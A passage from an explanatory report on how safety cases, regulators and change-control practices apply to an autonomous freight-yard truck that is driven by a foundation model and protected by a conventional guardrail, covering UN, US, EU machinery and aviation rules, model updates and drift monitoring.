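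For a foundation model, the reply is stronger than that record suggests, because the older alternative, a list of accepted techniques, isn't available. A written argument at least gives critics specific claims to attack. The builder should pay people from outside the project to attack them before the assessor arrives. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes two workshops for finding defeaters, with people from Britain's defence ministry and experts from the United States and Germany. For the yard truck, the most useful participants might be the people who load the trailers, because they know where the plastic sheeting ends up on a windy day.

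## Seeking approval from regulators

A finished safety case still has to satisfy the law, and different laws apply to the yard truck's two versions. The road truck needs whatever approval the country requires for motor vehicles, while the closed-site truck counts as machinery in the European Union. Aviation rules don't apply to either version, but they show what happens when a regulator continues to require separate parts.

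| Route | What the maker prepares | Who judges it | Parts or result | Learned components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A safety management system, a safety case and test results | An approval authority, before sale | The result, supported by an argument | No special rules yet |
| US federal rules | Certification to the existing vehicle safety standards | The maker, with the regulator able to investigate later | Results on each standard, none of them for automated driving | No special rules |
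| EU Machinery Regulation | A risk assessment and technical file | The maker, or an independent body for some learned safety functions | Each safety function, within the whole machine | Extra scrutiny if they perform a safety function |
| European aviation proposals | Evidence for each stage of development | The aviation authority | Parts, then the whole | Only some kinds of learning |

### One set of rules under two treaties

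On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum also amended about ninety existing regulations to suit vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

The rules exist in two versions because countries approve vehicles in different ways. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists one version as UN Regulation No. 185, which belongs to a 1958 treaty. Countries that apply a regulation under that treaty recognise one another's approvals. The other version, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, belongs to a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, where no authority approves vehicles before sale. A GTR has no direct legal force. *Notice and Request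 for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains that each country should start a process to bring some or all of the GTR into national law, and give written notice if it decides it can't.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. A country can accept the regulation but notify the UN that it won't apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the regulation would take effect "roughly one month" after the June vote, which doesn't fit the treaty procedure.

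The regulation covers goods vehicles of every weight class, so the road truck qualifies. Until it takes effect, a European builder has to use the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, which take a similar approach. According to their introduction on EUR-Lex, automated driving is so complex that the builder's documentation must supplement the performance tests and show that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

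### What the road truck's maker must show

The approval authority judges the company as well as the truck. The maker needs a safety management system, a set of rules for finding and controlling risks from development until the last vehicle leaves service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft GTR, says this system must undergo periodic independent audits, both internal and external. For the yard truck, an auditor might ask who can release new software, and who finds out when a depot replaces a damaged lidar with a different model.

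The submission centres on a safety case, which must describe the operational design domain, including weather, lighting, road types and other road users, and argue that the automated driving system (ADS) poses no unreasonable risk within that domain. The requirements are broad. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and another is that the system must reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. According to Sidley, the draft sets no numerical performance limits and doesn't mandate any particular technology.

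The maker therefore has to choose its own number and defend it, using a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this comparison is general and technology-neutral, and makers should explain how they apply it. The freight company's target of 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour matched the invented record of all human yard drivers, including tired and distracted ones. If careful drivers hit people half as often as yard drivers overall, the target becomes 5×10⁻⁸, and demonstrating it directly takes 60 million hours of failure-free running, double the original figure.

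Evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The maker must show that its simulator is credible, and the authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests. The draft guidance suggests four criteria for judging how well the tests cover the truck's work: the environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs notes that none of these criteria is enough alone. For example, a test programme could cover every road between the two depots without including a person crouching beside the road.

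The drafters considered giving more statistical guidance, at least for tests in which a person must take over from the system. A European Commission proposal from April removed references to numbers of users and statistical methods for choosing a sample size. It encourages makers to explain why they chose their scenarios and how many they ran. Another proposal encourages calculating how many people should take part in tests.

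The assessor then runs confirmatory tests, which may be virtual and may go beyond the operational design domain. These check the maker's evidence but can't replace it. If the truck passes 60 staged encounters, the 3/n rule supports only a failure rate below about 5% per encounter. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a proposal for the maker to repeat any test in which the assessor finds an apparent failure. If the maker gets the same result, it develops a remedy and provides evidence that the remedy works. If the results differ, the maker and assessor discuss the discrepancy and agree what to do.

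Repeating a test works well for a guardrail that applies written rules to the same lidar data, but it may reveal little about a foundation model whose path changes with small differences in light or wording. The maker's successful repeat would then be a second sample of the model's behaviour, so the assessor should ask for many more samples.

Under a proposal from SAE, the engineering society, the maker of a driving system would have to find the root cause of any collision in its road tests or the confirmatory tests. If the system contributed to the collision, the maker would have to show before approval how it had addressed the cause. Doing so is difficult if the cause lies in the model's weights, where engineers can't locate an error. If the system has a guardrail, the maker can at least fix whatever let the model's mistake reach the brakes and steering.

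### Where the rules meet the guardrail

The regulation also limits how cautious a guardrail can be, because it forbids the driving system from unreasonably disrupting traffic. The draft guidance allows ordinary interaction, such as slowing for a traffic light or waiting to turn. A guardrail that stopped the road truck for every drifting cardboard box would be much harder to justify.

The system needs a way to detect and respond to instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic. Under draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the maker can use remote staff for this or let the officer drive the vehicle. The road truck would still have to recognise that somebody was giving it an instruction, but it could then stop and call a remote operator instead of interpreting each gesture. This would move some of the uncertainty from the model to the radio link and the operator.

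The builder can't assume that an authority will accept every stop as safe. The regulation requires a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", and a Canadian proposal gives stopping in a lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space as examples. In July 2026, the experts postponed the question of what to do when the place where the vehicle stopped may have contributed to a collision. This is the same problem as the level crossing, and it matters for any truck whose guardrail can only brake.

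After sale, the maker must monitor its vehicles, report safety-relevant events and keep recorded driving data available. Makers have some discretion over what counts as reportable. An SAE proposal for the guidance would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity justify it. A later proposal, covered in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, refers to problems beyond "expected variability or acceptable degradation". A maker could classify a model's occasional odd path as expected variability, so the safety case should set the limit before the truck enters service.

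Reports of near misses could reveal trouble sooner than crashes do. The European Commission tested possible warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an existing driving dataset. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is promising, but this distance would provide little information about the risk of a worker stepping out from behind a pallet. For the yard truck, the number of dangerous paths the guardrail rejects each month would be more useful.

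### End-to-end models

*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, 2026) describes the UN framework as "strictly technology-neutral". An authority can therefore consider a truck driven by one large model, even though ISO 26262 has no way to split that model into separately verified units. The maker may still use ISO 26262 in its safety case, and probably will for the brakes and guardrail.

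Some governments doubt that neutrality is enough. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. In its paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan cites the difficulty of seeing how these systems make decisions, reproducing their behaviour and finding root causes after an accident. It wants to identify the issues and discuss possible requirements before amending the rules. The group responsible has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, so the first approvals will probably come before any special rules for these systems.

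The Netherlands suggested a different remedy the same month. Makers would operate an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Authorities would check the makers' processes and wouldn't need special tests for each AI product. This would suit a company that trains its own model, but it would work less well for the yard truck's builder, because the supplier carried out most of those processes before selling it the model. A separate UN group is drafting a reference document on AI that, according to GlobalAutoRegs, will treat data as a "safety-relevant engineering artefact".

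Another proposal would partly restore the practice of assessing components separately. Britain and its approval authority are considering whether a driving system could receive approval as a separate technical unit, as tyres and lights can. A supplier could then have the system assessed once and sell it to several vehicle makers. According to the British paper, however, the requirements are hard to divide, suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear.

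Approving a whole driving system makes more sense than approving the model inside it, because an authority can test how a system drives. Approving just the yard truck's guardrail might be better still, since engineers can specify which objects it must detect and how long it may take. But the approval would have to state the braking performance the guardrail needs, and each truck maker would have to show that its vehicle brakes that well with a loaded trailer.

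### The United States

American vehicle makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which measures how well an automated system drives. If the road truck keeps its cab and ordinary controls and meets the existing standards, its maker can sell it without first submitting a safety case to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). State rules may still restrict where it can operate.

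A truck without a cab is harder to certify because many standards assume a driver. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes proposals to remove requirements such as windscreen wipers for vehicles with no manual controls. Until those rules change, the maker can apply for an exemption. NHTSA now attaches operating conditions to exemptions and can revise them as a system develops, so it might first allow the truck on one quiet route at low speed. This path involves a human assessor only because the truck lacks equipment that older rules require, so a truck with the same foundation model and a complete cab could avoid the review.

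NHTSA relies heavily on evidence gathered after vehicles are sold. It received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. These reports, reports on driver-assistance systems, and NHTSA's follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. This approach can catch a fault that causes several minor crashes, but it is a poor way to discover that the truck doesn't recognise a crouching worker, because the first report might be of a death.

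The agency began work in March 2026 on performance requirements for automated driving. By law, such requirements and their test procedures must be practicable and stated in objective terms. "Stop before reaching a 0.8-metre dummy from 20 km/h" could meet those conditions, but "free of unreasonable risk" could hardly do so. Objective tests treat every maker alike and require less judgement from the regulator. However, a maker can train a model on scenes that closely resemble a published test, and the result would then be weak evidence of how the model performs in other scenes.

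The United States voted for GTR No. 26, but Sidley wrote before the vote that the country "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead revising its voluntary guidance. It plans chapters on safety cases, safety management systems and testing, and will accept comments until 31 July 2027.

Congress has considered making safety cases compulsory. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in February, would prohibit the sale of an automated vehicle unless its maker had developed one. The case would describe each hardware and software element, the hazard analyses, and the acceptance criteria its maker used. Such a case would be more an inventory than a decomposition, so the truck's maker could list the foundation model as one software element without showing how its parts work.

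The maker would give the safety case to NHTSA only on request. The bill would let the agency set "objective content requirements". These could make it easy to check that a safety case has a chapter on pedestrians, but meeting them wouldn't establish that the chapter's argument is sound. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that an earlier draft allowed commercial use without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". According to Smart Cities Dive, he also complained that makers wouldn't have to submit their safety cases routinely.

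A second bill dealt with commercial trucks. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) report in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that a House committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act in May 2026. Despite their headline, the full House hadn't passed it. The bill would give the transportation department two years to write a standard requiring makers to show, through a safety case, that an automated truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. It would also require remote drivers to hold suitable licences and work from the United States.

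The bill would also bar organisations that receive federal transport funding from buying lidar from countries of concern. If a publicly funded port operated the yard truck, the truck's builder might have to replace the lidar and then repeat, for the new sensor, the measurements that support the guardrail's detection limits.

Congress hadn't enacted the bill by early November. After that month's elections, Davis (2026) argued in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that lawmakers should abandon it and write a new one. The road truck's builder would still be wise to prepare a safety case, since it will need one for Regulation No. 185 and may need one if an accident is investigated.

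### The closed-site truck as machinery

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Under either law, the maker assesses the risks, compiles a technical file and declares that the machine meets the essential safety requirements. For most machinery, the maker can do this without outside approval.

The new regulation makes an exception for safety functions that rely on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A maker who sells such a safety component, or builds one into a machine, must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. This applies even if the maker follows every relevant European standard. When the component is built into a machine, this assessment covers only the component.

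The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model with fixed weights. It most naturally describes a machine that keeps learning in use, but the reference to machine learning could also cover behaviour the model learned before sale. A maker that adopts the narrow reading could avoid outside assessment for a fixed network that detects people, even though its errors would be as dangerous as those of a network that keeps learning. It would be safer to ask a notified body first.

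The essential requirements also bar learning machines from acting outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct these machines at any time to keep them safe. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the maker must ensure that the records last for a year. Driverless mobile machines must either work in an enclosed and protected area or detect people and obstacles around them. These rules set out what the truck must achieve but leave the choice of sensors and architecture to the builder.

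Without the guardrail, the model performs the safety function, and the maker probably needs a notified body. If a conventional guardrail performs that function, the maker can argue that the truck contains no learned safety function and assess it internally, as long as the safety case doesn't rely on the model to avoid people.

The same decision affects the truck's status under the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the act treats AI in machinery as high-risk if it is a safety component and the machinery law requires a third-party assessment. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. A conventional guardrail could keep the yard truck's model out of this category by removing the reason for the third-party assessment. Otherwise, it would be especially hard to show that the supplier's pretraining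 data meets the act's requirements.

The act originally applied these duties to AI in products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the supporting standards were late. Before placing the truck on the market, the builder should check the amended act for the final date and for how it divides duties with the Machinery Regulation. The act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to the road truck, because EU vehicle-approval law has to incorporate them separately.

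If a machine follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed for a legal requirement, authorities presume that it meets that requirement. Builders can use established machinery standards for the guardrail's electronics and brakes, but they have much less to use for a learned detector because the ISO/IEC specification on AI in safety functions is still unpublished. A notified body would therefore have to judge the detector largely from the maker's argument, as an approval authority does under Regulation No. 185.

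### Aviation's narrower opening

European aviation regulators have been more cautious about which learned systems to allow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into three levels. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 works with them as a team, and Level 3 acts more independently. EASA published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in a 2024 concept paper and issued its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. The yard truck's model, which drives without anyone supervising each decision, would be closest to Level 3.

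The concept paper covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. The model must finish learning before the system enters service. The paper leaves reinforcement learning for later, along with systems that keep learning in use.

EASA also extends the V-shaped development process into a W. Engineers specify what the learned component must do and under which conditions, prepare the data, train the model and verify it. They then convert the model into software for the aircraft's computer and verify it again, since conversion can change the model's behaviour. An assessor can inspect each stage, although the trained weights remain opaque.

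The standard ARP6983/ED-324, developed by the engineering body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE, similarly treats the learned part as a constituent with its own requirements and operating conditions within a larger system. Its first issue is narrower in scope than EASA's paper, because it covers only supervised learning that takes place before use. It excludes unsupervised learning, reinforcement learning and learning in service.

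A small network trained on labelled pictures of runways could fit these limits, and so could a similar detector for people in a freight yard. The truck's foundation model would not, because its supplier pretrained it on broad data for no particular aircraft or vehicle function, and may have used reinforcement learning to adjust its behaviour. The aviation approach offers more evidence to inspect than Regulation No. 185 does, partly because it excludes the systems for which that evidence is hardest to obtain.

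### What an authority needs to know

The UN's approach suits new technology because the road truck's builder can present a safety case now, using the lidar measurements and brake tests. A list of accepted techniques would exclude the truck until experts agreed on methods for foundation models, even if a simple guardrail already made it safe. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American vehicle administrators, supported the draft GTR's emphasis on performance requirements over prescriptive ones.

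An assessor who checks a prescribed technique mainly has to determine whether the maker used it properly. With a safety case, the assessor also has to decide whether the argument is good enough, even if every document is genuine. At the UN meeting in March 2026, Japan's representative said that the rules relied more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail limits, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An authority therefore needs people who understand lidar, statistics and machine learning, or outside experts who don't depend on the maker for work.

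The instructions for assessing systems under Regulation No. 185 are unfinished. According to a British paper from September, some of the regulation's requirements have no corresponding assessment, and some assessments have no corresponding requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the guidance document may not be approved until March 2027. That is about two months after the regulation should take effect, and the document won't add any binding obligations. The UN has set up a workshop where authorities can compare their interpretations, and it first met in October.

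Consistency between authorities matters because countries recognise each other's approvals. If one authority accepts a weak argument about the plastic sheet that hides a worker from the lidar, the truck could enter other countries whose experts would have rejected that argument. A maker might also choose the authority it expects to ask the fewest questions. China plans to base its national rules on the GTR but add more detailed provisions, which would leave less room for disagreement but make the rules somewhat less flexible.

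Authorities could set a few minimum requirements without returning to a full list of techniques. For a truck with a guardrail, they could ask for the detection limits in each kind of weather, every condition that disables the brakes, and an analysis that assumes the model always proposes a dangerous path. An authority with a small staff could check much of this itself. If the maker instead asks for credit because the model usually drives well, the authority should ask for evidence on the exact model in use and have an independent reviewer examine it, including the failed tests.

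## Changing the model after approval

The authority that approves the truck examines one version of its model. Within months, the supplier may release a better version, or the builder may want to fine-tune the model on pictures of crouching workers. Functional-safety standards handle such changes through impact analysis, in which engineers find the parts a change affects and verify them again. A small change then takes little work, provided the software has separate parts.

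### Impact analysis in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

Under IEC 61508, nobody may change released software without an authorised request. According to the 61508 Association's guide for assessors (2023), the request should give the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. Engineers then return to the appropriate phase of the lifecycle and re-verify the modules they changed and any others the change affects. They also repeat earlier tests to check that nothing else has stopped working, and revalidate the whole system as far as its SIL requires.

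*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes the form that one maker of industrial control systems used for software certified to SIL 2. Before committing a change, developers had to list the modified modules and their SILs, the affected library items, and the effects on the system's general functions. The completed forms were a crucial part of the safety case.

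ISO 26262 has similar steps, which iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles* summarises as request, analysis, evaluation, implementation and documentation. The standard also uses impact analysis to check reused components, according to Synopsys' *Change Management with Impact Analysis During Safety-Critical IP and SoC Development*.

If the builder corrected the guardrail's stopping distance for ice, the engineers would re-verify the function that calculates the distance and the speed limiter that uses the result. They would not need to re-verify the code that reads the lidar, because they can show that it never uses that function.

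Engineers can carry out an impact analysis on a retrained model too, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 allows, but the list of affected parts will include everything the model does, because all its behaviours share the same weights. The 61508 Association's guide treats even a new compiler optimisation setting as a significant modification, since an optimiser may remove a safety check that appears to do nothing. Engineers can inspect the compiler's output for the missing check, but they can't inspect a model's weights in the same way.

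### Side effects of fine-tuning

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Retain*, measured the side effects of fine-tuning five open vision-language-action models that control a simulated robot arm. They tuned only the part of each model that processes images, using scenes with altered camera views, and froze the parts that interpret instructions and choose movements. They ran each model on the same 10,030 episodes before and after tuning. The episodes covered altered camera views and six other conditions, such as reworded instructions, different lighting and rearranged objects.

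| Model | Success with altered camera views | Average change in the other six conditions | Worst change in any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 19.6% → 89.0% | −4.6 points | −10.7 points |
| NORA-1.5 | 6.0% → 34.7% | −10.1 points | −17.8 points |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 80.8% → 83.4% | −5.2 points | −12.4 points |
| π0.5 | 70.7% → 92.7% | −0.3 points | −3.9 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.2% → 94.5% | +1.4 points | −2.8 points |

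Changing only the vision part of a model can make it worse at following instructions, because the frozen parts then work from different visual information. Xu and colleagues also tuned each model for sensor noise, and nine of the ten resulting versions succeeded less often than before when instructions were reworded. X-VLA's overall success rate still rose from 69.3% to 76.3%, so a single average would have hidden this decline.

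The team found no general remedy. Training on a wider range of conditions produced larger overall gains, but every model still got worse in at least one condition. Penalising changes to the model's internal representation turned X-VLA's average loss in the other conditions into a gain of 1.2 points, but left OpenVLA-OFT with an average loss of 23.1 points.

Training a model to do safe tasks better can also make it better at dangerous ones. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models only on safe household tasks, then gave them dangerous tasks that needed the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a hob instead of a tray. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. In one of the ten task pairs, a model called π0 completed the dangerous task in 1% of attempts early in training and 31% at the end. Similarly,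 training a truck to reverse up to a dock more neatly might make it more likely to complete the manoeuvre when someone is standing there.

A system's behaviour can change even if the model's weights stay the same. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) kept a robot's control model frozen and added a layer that chooses among its proposed actions. Average success across 50 tasks rose from 76.3% to 78.6%, but success fell on eight of them, including by 30 percentage points on turning a dial.

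Training statistics may not reveal a change in the model's behavior either. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the robot model OpenVLA quickly brought its training accuracy to 100%, but its outputs on examples that had already been checked differed markedly from the original model's. The fine-tuning included no validation step, which might have revealed the problem sooner.

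These studies all involve robot manipulation, so their percentages don't apply to a truck. But they give an assessor good reason to reject a claim that an update affects only the behaviour it was meant to improve.

### Freezing the model or repeating the evidence

The simplest policy is never to change the model. TR 5469 partly follows this policy by allowing only a Level D model to keep learning in service. Its introduction explains that a model that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. The trucks could still record scenes for training a later version offline.

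A frozen model keeps its known errors while the yard changes around it. The builder may also have to change the model for reasons unrelated to any fault. Radlak and colleagues give the example of a new law that requires extra test cases, and recommend planning early in development for all foreseeable reasons to retrain.

If the safety case relies on how well the model drives, the builder has to gather the evidence again for each version. The 60,000 staged encounters would take 1,000 hours each time. The builder should also compare the simulator with real scenes again, because the new version may react to details that the old one ignored. Each version would also gather little fleet experience. If the company updated 1,000 trucks every month, each version would run for about 730,000 hours. Even with no failures, that would only support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 4×10⁻⁶ per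 hour, which is about forty times the target.

Organising the safety case better can reduce the work of repeating tests. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, tag the safety argument and express each item of evidence as a number or a logical formula. A software query can then highlight the evidence that a change has made invalid. They illustrate this with camera-based emergency braking on a factory vehicle. *The missing link* (2021) structures the safety case for a perception component around its task, so that engineers keep the claims and test data after retraining and recompute only the error limits.

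Both methods would suit a small network that detects people, but for the truck's foundation model, the query would highlight nearly all the evidence about its driving. The builder would also need fresh test scenes from time to time, because developers who see results from the same scenes after every update will start to tune the model to those scenes.

### Approving a plan of changes in advance

Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker of a medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new submission. The FDA's guidance covers both automatic updates and those that involve human review, so it allows more learning in service than TR 5469 does.

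According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says the methods section should include test data that the developers can't see, rules on which parts of the model may change, acceptance criteria and conditions for returning to the old version. Makers must also verify that an update doesn't degrade performance in areas it wasn't meant to change.

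For the yard truck, a plan might allow four rounds of fine-tuning a year on new yard images, but no new base model and no new type of site. Checking for side effects would be the hardest part, because nobody can list everything the truck's model does, whereas a device that measures one thing on a scan has only a few behaviours to check. Even with a partial list, testing can raise false alarms. If the builder runs 30 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a decline, a model that hasn't got worse will fail at least one 79% of the time. More lenient tests would reduce these false alarms but miss more real declines.

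The plan also has to specify which version to compare each update with. When a maker uses an existing device as the benchmark for a new one, American law requires it to compare the new device with the version of the old one that the FDA authorised before any changes under a change plan. The truck's builder could likewise compare each update with the approved model. If each of ten updates raised the rate of unsafe proposals by 5%, none would look alarming next to the version before it, but the tenth would have a rate 63% higher than the approved model's.

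TR 5469 suggests a similar "model change protocol", which the maker defines during safety planning. An authority would still have to agree that following the protocol makes a new approval unnecessary.

### Keeping the guardrail and replacing the model

The last option is to keep the same guardrail and argue that a new model only changes how often the guardrail has to act. In the formula *h* = *u* × *m*, *u* is the rate of unsafe proposals, and an update might triple it from one to three per thousand hours. If the guardrail still misses one in 10,000 of them, the truck's rate of dangerous failures rises from 10⁻⁷ to 3×10⁻⁷ per hour, three times the target.

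To meet the target again, the builder must show that *m* is no higher than about 3.3×10⁻⁵. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 90,000 unsafe proposals, all of which the guardrail must catch. The new model would need 30 million hours to produce them, so the fleet can't provide this evidence any faster than before.

The builder also can't assume that *m* has stayed the same, even if the guardrail hasn't changed, because *m* depends on which unsafe paths the model proposes. Suppose the guardrail misses one in 100,000 ordinary unsafe proposals, but misses every one in which a wet plastic sheet hides the worker from both sensors. With the old model, one in 20,000 unsafe proposals involved such a sheet.

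| Model | Unsafe proposals per 1,000 hours | Dangerous failures per hour | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 6×10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| Update, same mix of causes | 3 | 1.8×10⁻⁷ | No |
| Update, all extra proposals ordinary | 3 | 8×10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| Update, a sheet involved in 1 in 1,000 extra proposals | 3 | 2.1×10⁻⁶ | No, by a factor of 21 |

The rate of unsafe proposals triples in all three updates, but the danger rises by a third in one and about 35-fold in another. The builder therefore has to show several things:

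- The guardrail's software, lidar and brakes are the same as before, and it still copes with late or malformed paths from the new model.
- The new unsafe proposals don't have more causes in common with the guardrail's failures. Ruling out a shared cause behind one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 examples, which 100 trucks would need more than a year to collect.
- The new model doesn't put the truck in situations where the guardrail would act too late, such as passing the end of a trailer too fast.
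- The fallback can handle the extra stops, and staff won't respond to them by weakening the guardrail.

The argument is much easier if the original safety case already assumed that every proposal is dangerous, because tripling *u* then doesn't affect it. The builder would still have to check how often the truck meets people. If the new model chose routes past the busiest docks and met three people an hour instead of one, the guardrail's permitted miss rate would fall from 10⁻⁷ to about 3.3×10⁻⁸. Fixed route restrictions outside the model could prevent this increase in encounters.

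Counting the guardrail's rejections may not reveal that *u* has tripled. At the false-alarm rate calculated earlier, the guardrail makes about 360 needless stops in 10,000 hours, which 100 trucks running day and night accumulate in about four days. The old model would add 10 useful stops and the new one 30, so the total would rise only from 370 to 390, well within normal variation. Someone has to review the recordings to separate the dangerous paths from the false alarms.

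### Vehicle rules on software updates

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires vehicle makers to have a management system for software updates. For every update, the maker must check whether it affects a system that an authority has approved, and record the result. If the update changes what the authority approved, the maker must go back to the authority. The vehicle must also be able to restore the old version or reach a safe state if an update fails to install.

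These rules set out who must decide and what the road truck's maker must record, but not how to check whether a retrained model still drives as it did when the authority approved it. The UN's automated-driving group has yet to settle this. In May 2026, it listed "system updates and thresholds" among its topics for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

In the United States, regulators often learn of a bad update only from problems on the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November one. The starting date suggests that an update introduced the behaviour or made it worse.

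Waymo said the corrected software was on all its cars by 17 November 2025. The NTSB then began investigating further school-bus incidents in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025. Closer attention and more driving may explain some of the later reports. Even so, about a year after the update, it was still unclear whether the fix had worked, although Waymo had a large fleet and the error was clearly defined. An assessor should ask how the builder will check a correction on the road as well as in tests before release.

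### Models that the supplier hosts

If the builder runs the model on the supplier's servers instead of in the truck, the supplier could replace it, compress it or edit its standing instructions without notice. If the model is part of the safety function, such a change breaks the rule against changing the operational software without authorisation. The builder needs either its own copy of the weights or a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of every change.

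The builder can also send the model the same 500 recorded scenes every night and compare its paths with the approved ones. If a change affects 1% of scenes, the test has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it affects one scene in 10,000, the chance is 5%. The test can therefore catch an unannounced replacement, but a clean result doesn't show that the model is the same. If the safety case assumes every path is dangerous, a silent change doesn't necessarily undermine the argument about collisions, but it could still make the truck useless.

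### Drift and withdrawal from service

The truck can become less safe even if nobody changes its software. TR 5469 distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs stop resembling the training data, from concept drift, in which the right response to the same input changes. Winter or a replacement camera could cause data drift. If the company starts moving heavier trailers, the yard will look the same but the truck will need more room to stop, which is concept drift. A system that detects unfamiliar images might flag those from the new camera, but it couldn't detect the extra weight.

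TR 5469 also mentions the early drift detection method, which checks whether the model's errors are coming closer together. This requires a record of when the model has made an error, but nobody marks the truck's paths as right or wrong in service. The nearest substitute is the set of dangerous paths found by reviewing the guardrail's rejections, which leaves out any dangerous paths the guardrail missed.

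Drift in the guardrail is more serious than drift in the model, because the safety case relies on the guardrail. The builder should decide before approval which signals will mean taking a truck out of service. The examples below are invented.

| Signal | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A recording shows that the guardrail accepted a path that would have hit someone | A shared cause nobody had listed, or a faulty rule | Stop every truck until engineers understand why |
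| Reviewed unsafe proposals reach three times the approved rate | A bad update or data drift | Stop using the new model, and investigate the mix of causes |
| The lidar gets too few returns from a test target at the gate | A dirty or ageing lidar | Stop that truck |
| A daily brake test exceeds the assumed stopping distance | Worn brakes, a heavier load or ice | Stop that truck, and check the others |
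| The model's identifier or its answers to the fixed scenes change | An unannounced update | Keep the trucks parked until someone authorises the change |

The first signal justifies stopping the whole fleet after a single event. At the target rate, a fleet of 1,000 trucks would have only about a 7% chance of a dangerous failure in a month, so recording one is a strong reason to doubt that the fleet meets the target. Restoring the old model is a good response to a bad update, but if the yard has changed, the old model may be just as unsuited to the new conditions.

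Withdrawal can also be partial. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after three drove into restricted construction zones and another tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recalls. The freight company could similarly stop using its trucks in rain or near one group of docks, if it has separate evidence that they are safe in the remaining conditions.
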